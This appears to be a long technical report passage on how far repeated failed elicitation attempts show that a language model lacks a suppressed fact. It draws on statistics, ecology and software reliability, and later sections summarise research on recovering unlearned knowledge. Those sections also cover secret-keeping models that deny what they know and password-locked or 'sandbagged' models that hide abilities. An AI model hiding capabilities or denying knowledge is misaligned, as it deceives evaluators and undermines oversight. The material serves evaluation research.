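Most published measurements come from models that rate or classify text. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven openly available models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports repeated numerical estimates from Qwen3-8B, a small model. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, used an automatic judge to score how far Gemini models went to please users, with about 25 responses to each of 350 prompts. *GYROval* (2026) covers models' choices between values in about 224 short scenarios, each run 30 or 50 times.

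Bay and Yearick analyzed logs in which two Llama models had tried mathematics problems 10,000 times each. Their figures are closer to elicitation because they measure whether a model produced a correct answer.

| Source | Results compared | ρ | What the results were worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Martinez | Ten verdicts on the same answer | 0.50–0.93 | 1.07–1.81 independent verdicts |
| *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* | Two estimates of the same quantity | 0.97 | 1.02 independent estimates |
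| Keough | Scores of responses to the same prompt | 0.17 | 8,830 responses worth about 1,716 |
| *GYROval* | Repeated choices in the same scenario | close to 1 | 6,338–11,200 choices worth 214–296 |
| Bay and Yearick | Correctness of answers to the same problem | 0.41–0.61 | 10,000 answers per problem worth about 2 |

The effective sample sizes in the last column are for estimating averages, so they don't measure how strongly a run of failures supports absence. The very high correlation in *GYROval* is also partly due to the temperature of zero used in its main runs. At that setting, a model chooses its most likely next word almost every time, so repeated answers were nearly identical.

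Zhang and Martinez's range is for the easier of their two sets of answers, half of which were correct. They compared correct answers only with other correct ones, and incorrect with incorrect, so the correlation does not just reflect the difference between the two. They also tested a statistical model that ignores the correlation. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and data, its supposed 95% intervals for the rate at which the judges accepted wrong answers never contained the value calculated from human labels. Intervals from a beta-binomial model, which uses the same beta-distributed rates as the calculation above, contained that value in 90% of cases on the easier set and 57% on the harder one. Most of the misses on the harder set came from judges that did no better than chance.

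Evaluators can't assume that a ρ from this table applies to their own searches. The Llama models solved between 27% and 93% of the mathematics problems on a typical attempt, whereas an attempt to elicit a forbidden fact may succeed once in 1,000. When success is that rare, even a tiny ρ can matter. If one prompt in ten elicits the fact 1% of the time and the others never do, ρ is only 0.009. Yet 1,000 attempts with one randomly chosen prompt have a 90% chance of finding nothing, compared with 37% for independent attempts at the same average rate.

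### When each answer depends on the last

Attempts can also be correlated because one leads to the next. For example, an evaluator might make repeated attempts within one long conversation, where the model tends to stay on the topic it has just discussed. Good–Turing estimates can then be very inaccurate.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) illustrates the problem with a "sticky" sequence, which usually repeats the previous item but occasionally draws a new one at random from a very large set. Suppose a conversation works this way, with 10,000 equally likely facts and a 1% chance of a fresh draw at each answer. After 1,000 answers, the model has typically revealed about 11 facts, so the missing mass is 99.9%. But the facts appear in runs that average about 100 answers, so hardly any fact appears exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate therefore averages about 0.01%,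 and in most conversations it is exactly zero.

Pananjady and colleagues show that this error arises more generally. If fresh draws occur no more than a quarter of the time and there are enough kinds relative to the sample size, unseen kinds hold at least three-quarters of the probability on average. The average Good–Turing estimate, however, is no higher than the chance of a fresh draw. A longer sequence does not remove the error if the number of kinds grows with it.

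Good–Turing fails here because it leaves out only one answer at a time, and in a sticky sequence the answers just before and after usually contain the same fact. Pananjady and colleagues' repair is to leave out a whole window of neighboring answers as well:

1. Choose a window long enough for the sequence to forget where it was.
2. For each answer, ignore all other answers within that distance on either side.
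3. Check whether the same fact appears anywhere in the remaining answers.
4. Take the share of answers whose fact does not appear there as the estimate of the missing mass.

If the window leaves out only the answer itself, this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate. In the example, a window of 300 answers on either side would give an average estimate of about 93%, which is much closer to the truth.

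The window removes most of the bias but adds no information. The mean squared error is at best on the order of the *mixing time* divided by n, where the mixing time is roughly the number of steps before the starting point has little effect on the sequence. Here the mixing time is about 140 answers, so 1,000 answers carry about as much information as seven independent ones, and a single estimate could be far from its average.

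The guarantee also requires evaluators to choose the window without looking at the data. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) extends the method to a broader class of sequences, as long as the dependence between answers fades exponentially with the distance between them. But an instruction at the start of a conversation may influence every later answer equally, and then no window is long enough.

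Fading dependence affects a run of failures less than an unknown success rate does. Suppose an evaluator wants a particular fact, and 10% of fresh draws in the sticky conversation would reveal it. The chance that 1,000 answers all miss it is 0.9 × 0.999^999, or about 33%, whereas 1,000 independent answers would almost certainly reveal it. But the chance of missing the fact still falls exponentially as the conversation gets longer, though about 100 times more slowly than with independent answers, so a conversation ten times as long would have almost no chance of missing it.

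### Making attempts less alike

Evaluators can reduce the correlation by spreading the same number of attempts over more prompts. The table assumes that each prompt's rate is drawn independently from a beta distribution with a mean of 10%.

| How the evaluators use 50 attempts | Chance that all fail, ρ = 0.1 | Chance that all fail, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 50 times | 17% | 63% |
| 5 prompts, 10 times each | 2.6% | 22% |
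| 10 prompts, 5 times each | 1.3% | 9% |
| 50 prompts, once each | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last row matches independent attempts because no two attempts share a prompt. Real prompts will seldom be that independent. Fifty paraphrases of one question can all fail for the same reason, and an obscure fact may be hard to elicit with any of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the related point that averaging over more samples and prompts can reduce the variation from those sources, but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the model, the temperature or the scoring method. To reduce that effect, researchers have to vary the choice itself.

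The evidence on wording is mixed. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares a plain prompt with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates looking up documents, and reports that prompt style explains little of the variation in results. But Calderon and colleagues found that restoring a fact's original context made a large difference, so changing what the model has to do with a fact seems more promising than paraphrasing the question.

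In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models classified the relationship between pairs of sentences. Their errors were so correlated (0.39 on average) that the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature barely changed this figure, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. All nine models received the same new prompt each time, so the result shows that a particular wording did not cause them to err together. This doesn't mean rewording is useless, because the result doesn't show how alike one model's answers to different wordings are.

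None of these measurements shows whether changing the language helps. *GYROval* includes English and Russian versions of its scenarios, but its design effects describe repeated runs of the same scenario, not agreement between the two languages. A model might recall a fact more easily in the language it read it in, so trying several languages is sensible, but evaluators shouldn't count the attempts as independent.

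The evidence for changing the method is better. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model further on unrelated text, Gekhman and colleagues used a classifier, and both groups found knowledge that ordinary prompting had missed. A change of method can therefore reduce the undetectable share as well as the correlation between attempts.

Grading matters too. If an automatic grader doesn't recognize a paraphrase of the forbidden fact, it will mark every such answer as a failure. Keough had four model judges score the same 1,200 responses three times each, and found that about half of the noise in the scores came from differences between judges. Rescoring with the same judge cannot remove that half. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and on average only 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. Evaluators therefore have good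 reason to use a second grader that works differently.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent attempts. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *GYROval*, two models sold under different names, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, made identical choices in all 214 scenarios for which they gave valid answers.

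This matters when changing the **operator**, the person or system that devises the attempts, because evaluators increasingly use language models to write their prompts. None of these studies measured how similar different operators' elicitation attempts are. The closest evidence is Kohli's estimate that ten human labels were equivalent to about four to six independent ones, while labels from the nine models on the same tasks were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. This is a reason to include several people as well as several models, although people who agree less when classifying sentences won't necessarily think of more varied ways to extract a fact.

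## When the dependence between attempts is unknown

Evaluators could correct for correlation between attempts if they knew its strength, but they can't estimate it from a record in which every attempt failed. With the beta-distributed rates used above, 50 straight failures have a 63% chance if attempts succeed 10% of the time on average and ρ is 0.5. Fifty independent attempts that each have a 0.9% chance of success have the same chance of all failing. The record fits both cases equally well, although the average success rate is about eleven times as high in the first.

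Fitting the correlation to a run of failures doesn't help, because perfect correlation always fits best, whatever the truth. The chance that every attempt fails can't exceed the chance that the first one does, and for any average success rate between 0 and 100%, it reaches that maximum only when the attempts are perfectly correlated. Information about the correlation has to come from elsewhere, such as positive controls, which are facts the model is known to hold. Even a record with many successes can leave the correlation uncertain.

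### Similar fits, different answers

*Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (Royle, 2006) analyzes records of five bird species at 50 stops along a survey route, each visited 11 times in about a month. It fits five occupancy models that differ only in how the detection probability varied among the stops where a species lived. The table shows the results for tree swallows, which observers recorded at 29 of the 50 stops. The misfit score is the deviance, a standard measure of the gap between a model's predictions and the records.

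| How detection varies among occupied stops | Misfit (lower is better) | Estimated share of stops with swallows | Implied chance of swallows at a stop with no detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every stop | 43.7 | 59% | 2% |
| Depends on the number of birds | 19.6 | 64% | 6% |
| Two kinds of stop | 8.8 | 67% | 20% |
| Bell curve for the log odds of detection | 9.7 | 78% | 47% |
| Beta distribution | 9.8 | 92% | 80% |

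The last three models fit about equally well, yet they estimate that swallows live at 33, 39 and 46 of the 50 stops. After 11 visits to a particular stop without a detection, someone could defend any probability from 20% to 80% that swallows live there. The standard errors reflect only part of this uncertainty. The beta model's standard error is 29 percentage points, but the two-kinds model's is only 7 because it assumes that there are two kinds of stop.

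The disagreement was smaller for other species. Blue jays seemed about equally detectable everywhere, and the four models that let detection vary estimated that catbirds occupied 43–47% of stops. Royle concluded that the problem is important but need not prevent useful estimates. But all his models assumed that observers made no false reports. For the common yellowthroat, his best-fitting model raised the estimate from 72% to 77%, whereas Royle and Link's model, which allowed for false reports, lowered it to 36% on what appear to be the same records.

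### Sites where detection is very unlikely

To check that the swallows were not a fluke, Royle constructed a case in which he knew the answer. A species lives at 75% of sites, surveyors visit each site five times, and the log odds of detection follow a bell curve centered on a detection probability of 12%. He then found the beta model whose predictions came closest. It puts the species at 91% of sites. For every 1,000 sites, the two models predict:

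| Number of visits with a detection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve model, species at 75% of sites | 630 | 222 | 97 | 37 | 11 | 2 |
| Beta model, species at 91% of sites | 630 | 223 | 96 | 37 | 11 | 2 |

With 200 sites, a standard test would reject the wrong model about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would reject the right one. Judging by Royle's measure of the difference between the predictions, surveyors would need more than 300,000 sites to have a good chance of telling the models apart. The closest two-kinds model is almost as hard to rule out, and in that model the species occupies only 62% of sites.

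The statistician William Link had described the same difficulty in 2003 for estimates of how many animals live in an area. To see how it arises, suppose a species lives at 40% of sites, and each visit to one of them has a 50% chance of detecting it. Now suppose instead that it lives at 80% of sites, with a 50% chance of detection per visit at half of them and no chance at the other half. Both descriptions predict the same records, however many visits the surveyors make.

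Link's general argument doesn't require any site to be undetectable. With T visits per site, the predicted numbers of sites with one, two, and up to T detections depend only on the occupancy ψ and on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^T across occupied sites. If each of these averages is c times as large under distribution A of p as under distribution B, then A with occupancy ψ and B with occupancy cψ predict identical records.

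Common distributions seldom match exactly, but they can come very close because a site with a tiny detection probability looks almost like an empty one. If p is 1%, five visits miss the species 95% of the time. In Royle's constructed case, the beta model has roughly 160 occupied sites per 1,000 with a detection probability below 2%, and the bell-curve model has about 20. That accounts for most of the difference between 910 and 750 occupied sites. The records provide a lot of information about sites where detection is reasonably likely, but the estimated number of sites with a detection probability near zero depends on the shape of the assumed curve.

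Royle tried 10 and 20 visits per site and still found some pairs of models that made nearly the same predictions with very different occupancies. Reducing the variation in detection helped more. When he halved the spread of the log odds of detection, the occupancy in the closest beta model fell from 91% to 77%, compared with a true value of 75%. When he also raised the typical detection probability from 12% to 27%, it fell to just under 76%. The models were still almost impossible to tell apart, but their occupancies now differed little.

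Royle therefore advises surveyors to deal with the problem before they collect data, by standardizing their searches, recording conditions that affect detection and using methods that detect the species more often. More elaborate models can't repair the data afterward. For evaluators, this is a reason to work on a stronger elicitation method before taking more samples with a weak one.

### Worst-case priors

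Software engineers have a similar problem when they run many tests on a program that must almost never fail, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A passed test corresponds to a failed search, and a malfunction to a find. The usual calculation treats the tests as independent, but a run of easy inputs can make them all pass together.

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution for the malfunction rate, and few assessors can justify a complete one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only what they can defend about the prior. The calculation then uses the least favorable of all the priors consistent with those statements.

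*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method. In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that a program malfunctions in fewer than 1 in 2,000 uses, and claims nothing more. Before any tests, the worst prior puts the 99% on a rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and the other 1% on a program that malfunctions every time, which makes the chance of a malfunction on the next use 1.05%. A single pass rules out a program that always malfunctions, so the figure drops quickly, to 0.057% after 50 passed tests and 0.0504% after 1,000.

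The figure can never drop below 0.05%, even after a billion passed tests, because the worst prior gives no weight to any lower rate. Bishop and colleagues admit that this is too conservative to represent what a real expert believes. They suggest asking how likely the program is to have no faults. If the assessor puts that probability at 10%, as part of the original 99%, the figure after 1,000 passed tests is 0.042%, and at 90% it is 0.003%. In both cases, enough passed tests can bring confidence in a perfect program arbitrarily close to certainty.

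These calculations still assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, dropped that assumption by using the *Klotz model*, in which each result depends on the one before. It has two parameters:

- x is the overall chance that a test produces a malfunction.
- λ is the chance that a malfunction follows another malfunction.

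To keep the overall rate at x, the chance of a malfunction after a pass must be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The chance of passing n tests in a row is therefore

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the chance of passing all n tests reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is larger than x, malfunctions come in bursts. If λ is 1, every test repeats the first result, so the chance of passing them all is 1 − x, no matter how many tests there are.

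A record with no malfunctions can't show whether they occur independently or in bursts. One program might malfunction independently in 1 of 10,000 tests. Another might malfunction ten times as often, but in bursts that average ten malfunctions. In both programs, a malfunction or burst starts about once in 10,000 tests, so each has about a 37% chance of passing 10,000 in a row.

### When passing tests lowers confidence

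*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024) describes an assessor who needs to show that a program malfunctions in at most 1 of 10,000 uses. Assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain used the same target for a protection system. The assessor starts out 75% confident that the program malfunctions in at most 1 of 100,000 uses. In a second example, about a reactor protection system simple enough that it could be free of faults, the assessor is 70% confident that the program has none.

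The table applies their formula to both examples. "Doubt" is the assessor's probability, before testing, that the results are positively correlated, and 5% is an illustrative value.

| Tests passed | Rate at most 1 in 100,000, no doubt | Rate at most 1 in 100,000, 5% doubt | Possibly perfect program, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
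| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 93% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% | 93% |

Each percentage is the lowest confidence in the 1-in-10,000 target that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. If the assessor has no doubt about independence, this confidence rises toward certainty as runs without a malfunction accumulate. With a 5% doubt, it peaks at about 90% and then falls sharply, even though the program still hasn't malfunctioned. Salako and Zhao proved that any doubt eventually has this effect unless the assessor allows some chance that the program is perfect. Suspecting negative correlation, where a malfunction makes another one less likely, hardly changes the result.

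The collapse occurs because, under the worst prior, a longer clean record increasingly favors a bad program over a good one. This prior assumes that a good program malfunctions at a rate of exactly once in 100,000 uses, so its chance of passing 500,000 tests is only 0.7%, and that chance keeps falling as tests are added. It also assumes that a bad program is only just worse than the target and that its results are perfectly correlated, so it has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

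Salako and Zhao give realistic reasons for suspecting strong correlation. The test inputs may all be easy, or the automatic check on the program's output may miss malfunctions. People who evaluate language models have similar worries about weak prompts and graders that miss paraphrases.

This is consistent with the rule that a failed search can't be evidence of presence, because the assessor's claim is about a rate, not about absence. A perfect program always passes, so each pass supports the claim that there are no faults at least as well as it supports any alternative. But a long enough run of passes is evidence against a low but nonzero failure rate, because even a program with such a rate should eventually fail. Likewise, if a model couldn't guess a fact, more failed attempts can never make it less likely that the model lacks the fact. They could weaken the claim that the model produces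 the fact once in 100,000 attempts.

### Why a few malfunctions can reassure

Salako and Zhao consider whether self-driving cars are as safe as the average human driver, with at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. The developers aim for a rate 100 times lower. If the cars have no fatal events, doubts about independence eventually undermine confidence, as before. Surprisingly, confidence can recover if there have been a few fatal events. Each additional event greatly increases the number of miles needed, especially if the events come one right after another.

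As a simplified example, suppose a safe fleet averages one fatal event per 10 billion miles, independently, and an unsafe fleet averages one per 100 million miles with perfect correlation, so that either every mile has a fatal event or none does. Over 50 billion miles, the safe fleet would average five events and have only a 0.7% chance of none, while the unsafe fleet would almost certainly have none. A clean record therefore favors the unsafe fleet by about 150 to 1.

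Now suppose there was exactly one event. The results were not all the same, so the attempts cannot be perfectly correlated. The unsafe fleet's events could still come in bursts, but even with the burst length that fits best, it has only a 0.1% chance of producing a single isolated event. The safe fleet has a 3.4% chance, so the record now favors it by about 30 to 1.

Salako and Zhao describe confidence as eventually approaching certainty in such cases, but this comparison suggests that confidence would recover only temporarily. If only one event had occurred after a trillion miles, the safe fleet would be a very poor explanation, because it should have had about 100. An unsafe fleet whose events came in extremely rare bursts would fit better, although a typical burst would mean a fatal event on each of several thousand consecutive miles.

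Evaluators looking for a single fact can't be reassured in this way, since one success would show that the model holds the fact, unless it was a lucky guess. Successes on comparison facts are more useful because they show that the attempts are not all bound to fail, although the forbidden fact might still be harder to elicit.

### Evidence or prior?

No real fleet behaves like the one with thousands of fatal miles in a row, so the collapse in confidence may reflect only an extreme prior rather than a weakness in clean records. Salako and Zhao's first paper provides a way to check this, because it uses complete priors for the malfunction rate and takes the worst case only over how the results might depend on one another.

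The paper describes three assessors who all expect a malfunction rate of 1 in 10,000 on average but spread their belief around it differently. Their initial confidence that the program meets the 1-in-10,000 target is 60%, 63% and 83%. All three have a 5% doubt about positive correlation, and the paper shows that their worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls to zero.

Confidence falls much faster for some assessors than for others. By Salako and Zhao's formula, confidence after a million passed tests is about 0.8% for the first assessor, 17% for the second and 91% for the third, whose confidence would still be about 83% after a billion. The third assessor gives better than even odds to a rate below one in a million, so finds a long clean record much less surprising than the other two do, who give almost no weight to such low rates.

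The collapse therefore results mostly from a prior that gives little probability to excellent programs. The Klotz model also makes the bad alternative extreme. If the correlation is less than perfect, it fades from one test to the next, as in the sticky conversation, so a bad program's chance of passing every test still falls exponentially. In the worst case the correlation is perfect, so the chance does not fall this way.

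A less dramatic limit remains even with a generous prior. In the reactor example, confidence levels off at 93% because the tests can't distinguish a perfect program from a bad one that would pass them all. The ceiling is approximately

(probability of no faults) / (probability of no faults + doubt)

With a 70% probability of no faults and a 5% doubt, the ceiling on confidence is 0.70/0.75, or about 93%. If the doubt rises to 30%, the ceiling falls to 70%, so testing adds nothing to the assessor's initial confidence. The undetectable share u limits the evidence from failed searches in the same way, and this limit is a real weakness of that evidence.

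Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, help separate the effect of worst-case priors from the effect of correlation. They assume that tests are independent and calculate the lowest probability that a program will handle its next m uses correctly. Every pass raises this probability and every malfunction lowers it, so worst-case reasoning makes a clean record alarming only when independence is also in doubt.

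Worst-case reasoning still requires many tests. With a uniform prior on the malfunction rate, 4,602 passed tests give 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will be free of malfunctions. If an assessor states only how much of that prior lies below one in a million and below one in 10,000, the worst prior consistent with those two amounts requires 46,861 passed tests. Salako and Muhammad explain that a worst-case prior is a conservative reading of the evidence and does not describe what the assessor believes. The worst prior also depends on the claim, so a prior that is conservative for the malfunction rate may not be conservative for the next 46 uses.

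Worst-case priors seem most useful to evaluators for checking how much a conclusion depends on assuming independence. If a program that can't be perfect passes 100,000 tests, the 99% upper limit on its malfunction rate might be about 1 in 21,000. Salako and Zhao found that being only about a third of 1% unsure of independence could raise that limit to 1 in 10. When a conclusion is this sensitive to the assumption, they advise assessors to look for separate evidence against the pessimistic explanations, for instance by confirming that the test inputs are representative and that the automatic check detects malfunctions.

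## How often elicitation finds knowledge that is there

Weak prompts and unreliable graders produce long runs of failures whether or not a model knows the forbidden fact. Evaluators can check for both problems with *positive controls*, cases where they already know the knowledge is present. Failure to find the forbidden fact is much stronger evidence that the model lacks it if the same search finds 45 of 50 controls than if it finds only 5.

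Talkie-1930 scored 34.5% on events from before its cutoff. Those events were easy controls because nobody had tried to remove them from its training data. A harder and more useful control is a fact or ability that the model has but doesn't show when simply asked.

### Hiding knowledge on purpose

Researchers usually create such controls by hiding something themselves. In *unlearning*, developers train a model further to suppress facts it knows, usually to protect private data or remove dangerous knowledge. Any of these facts that remain in the model can serve as controls.

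In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets. One version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another adapts its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows a coded instruction in the prompt but doesn't reveal what the instruction says. These models used their secrets about as well as ordinary models that had the same information in the prompt, which confirms that they had the secret knowledge.

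*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can enter the password to confirm that the ability is still there, a check that unlearning doesn't provide. If nobody can recover an unlearned fact, the training may have hidden it well or destroyed it, and a model without the fact is no longer a positive control.

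### Recovery rates by method

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to three models and then tried to recover the suppressed facts. The table summarizes what share of the suppressed answers to direct questions each recovery method restored across the 18 combinations of model and unlearning method.

| Recovery method | Lowest | Median | Highest |
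|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 4% | 36% | 96% |
| Stressing the question's key words | 0% | 30% | 95% |
| Storing the model's weights less precisely | 0% | 58% | 87% |
| Whichever of the three worked best on each model | 4% | 76% | 96% |

An evaluator who tried all three methods on every model would do at least as well as the results in the last row. The methods often failed on different models. After one kind of unlearning, repeated sampling recovered 91% of the answers from Qwen3-32B, while the other two methods recovered none. After another kind, repeated sampling recovered 18% from Qwen3-14B, but storing the weights less precisely recovered 80%.

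The 4% in the last row may be low because the unlearning method destroyed the facts, rather than because elicitation failed to find them. The method also halved the model's score on a reasoning test, which suggests that it damaged more than the targeted facts.

For the secret-keeping models, Cywiński and colleagues had a smaller model guess each secret from the output of an elicitation method. The best methods had the secret-keeping model continue a reply the researchers had started, or write the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, although a blind guess at the gender would be right half the time. All the methods were largely ineffective when the researchers asked directly for the secret word. They did notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, because the training had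 mainly suppressed the English word. This is some evidence that changing the language can make attempts less alike.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares elicitation methods on password-locked Mistral models and on "circuit-broken" ones, whose training disrupts their internal activity as well as their answers. The table shows test accuracy after elicitation. "Base" and "instruct" are versions of Mistral before and after training to follow instructions.

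| Elicitation method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Starting the model's reply | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Training the whole model on correct answers | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training a few selected components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

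The last row is the new method that Niyigaba and colleagues propose. It retrains only the components whose links to related components weaken most when the model underperforms.

The ranking of methods depends on how the researchers hid the ability. Worked examples did twice as well as full training on the password-locked base model, but less than half as well on the circuit-broken one. An evaluator who measured detection only on password-locked models would rely on worked examples, which on a circuit-broken model would score about the same as guessing on a four-option test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blinded exercise with ten test models and noted that this was too few for a statistical guarantee.

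### What repeated sampling finds

Developers have often judged whether unlearning worked by checking a model's single most likely answer. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) compared that answer with many sampled ones, using a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted a leak whenever an answer contained the right keyword. The most likely answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampled answers revealed it. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a leak was above 10%.

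Their bound extends the rule of three to searches with some successes. After 1,024 answers, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is 0.29% with no leaks, 0.46% with one and 1.7% with ten. The bound can exceed 10% even when the leak rate is lower, because it also depends on the number of answers. With 28 answers it exceeds 10% even if none of them leaks, while with 1,024 answers about 8.5% would have to leak for it to get that high.

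Scholten and colleagues also sampled 1,024 of Phi-1.5's answers to single questions from TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors that a model can't have learned elsewhere. Pairs of unlearning methods that scored the same on the most likely answer produced very different spreads of sampled answers. They graded how closely each answer matched the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their bound for graded scores adds a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where α is the permitted error rate and n is the number of answers. With an α of 5% and 1,024 answers, the margin is 3.8 percentage points. Evaluators who can grade each answer as a success or failure get a much tighter limit when nothing leaks. Scholten and colleagues note that their analysis covers only fixed prompts.

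Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with the number of answers. They sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers leaks. If c of n answers leaked, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k answers that include a leak:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, if 2 of 200 answers leaked, a group of 64 has a 54% chance of including at least one of them. Using every possible group gives a steadier estimate than sampling 64 answers once and checking whether any leaked.

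They tested suppressed versions of LLaMA-3.2-1B on TOFU, LLaMA2-7B on news articles and Zephyr-7B on hazardous knowledge. The table shows some of the TOFU results. A second model graded each answer by checking whether it implied the true one.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the facts, no unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
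| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Never saw the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to make a model truly forget. The last row complicates this, because a model that never saw the facts "leaked" them within 128 answers for 62% of the questions. These must be lucky guesses or grading errors. One news question was which number had replaced bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model that had never seen the article gave the right answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

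Against this baseline, NPO's 74.5% is modest evidence that knowledge survives, and BLUR-NPO's 55.2% is no evidence of it. Failures are also weak evidence of absence. For a typical question, the chance of 128 straight failures is 25.5% for the NPO model and 37.8% for the model without the facts, a likelihood ratio of 0.67. Such a run of failures would lower a 50% prior that the knowledge survives only to 40%.

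RULE-GradDiff, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues developed, has the opposite problem, because the model it produces gives the right answer far less often than a model that never learned the facts. As with multiple-choice questions, a score that far below the untrained model's suggests that the model is avoiding the right answer rather than lacking it. Reisizadeh and colleagues count the low score as success, and it does keep the facts from users.

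Besides temperature, a cutoff called *top-p* affects what repeated sampling can find. Many systems use it to limit each choice to the most likely next words whose probabilities add up to a given share. With the cutoff at 20%, leakage in the TOFU tests hardly rose with more answers, even at a high temperature. At that setting, if the most likely word has a probability above 20%, the model can choose only that word. Evaluators who sample 1,000 answers this way may get almost the same answer 1,000 times, and they will miss any answer that starts with a word the cutoff excludes.

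### Reading the probability directly

Evaluators who can see a model's output probabilities can calculate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear in a sample. They write the forbidden fact after the prompt and multiply the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. Suppose the first word has a probability of 0.01%, the second 80% and the third 90%. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0072%, or about 1 in 14,000. Evaluators can calculate this in a single run of the model, whereas a thousand samples would miss the answer 93% of the time.

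The calculation covers only one wording, so the model's total chance of revealing the fact is at least as high. Evaluators also need a comparison, since a model usually gives some probability to any plausible answer, true or false. A probability of 1 in 14,000 is no sign of knowledge if a similar model that was not trained on the fact gives it 1 in 15,000, but it is a strong sign if that model gives it 1 in ten million.

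*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B's first choice was right on 17.2% of questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, but the right answer was among its top five choices 57.9% of the time. Some of that increase must come from having five guesses instead of one.

A model can encode a correct answer yet give it a low output probability. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2% and the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", practically zero. When they asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, the model put the probability at 98%, but it gave the same probability for the wrong answer "BMW Group". Only a classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked "Volvo Buses" first. For 7.2% of all their questions, the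 classifier picked out a correct answer that had an output probability below 1% and did not appear in 1,000 samples.

### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

One prompt's probability says little about the prompts that evaluators haven't tried. Jones and colleagues forecast how well the best prompt in a much larger set would work, in five steps:

1. Calculate the probability p that each test prompt produces the target text.
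2. Keep the ten highest probabilities.
3. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the larger number of prompts, and convert the score back to a probability.

If the line holds, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the best prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of working, and the best in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 100,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, or by a sixth. Repeating that reduction gives:

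| Number of prompts | Forecast chance for the best prompt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
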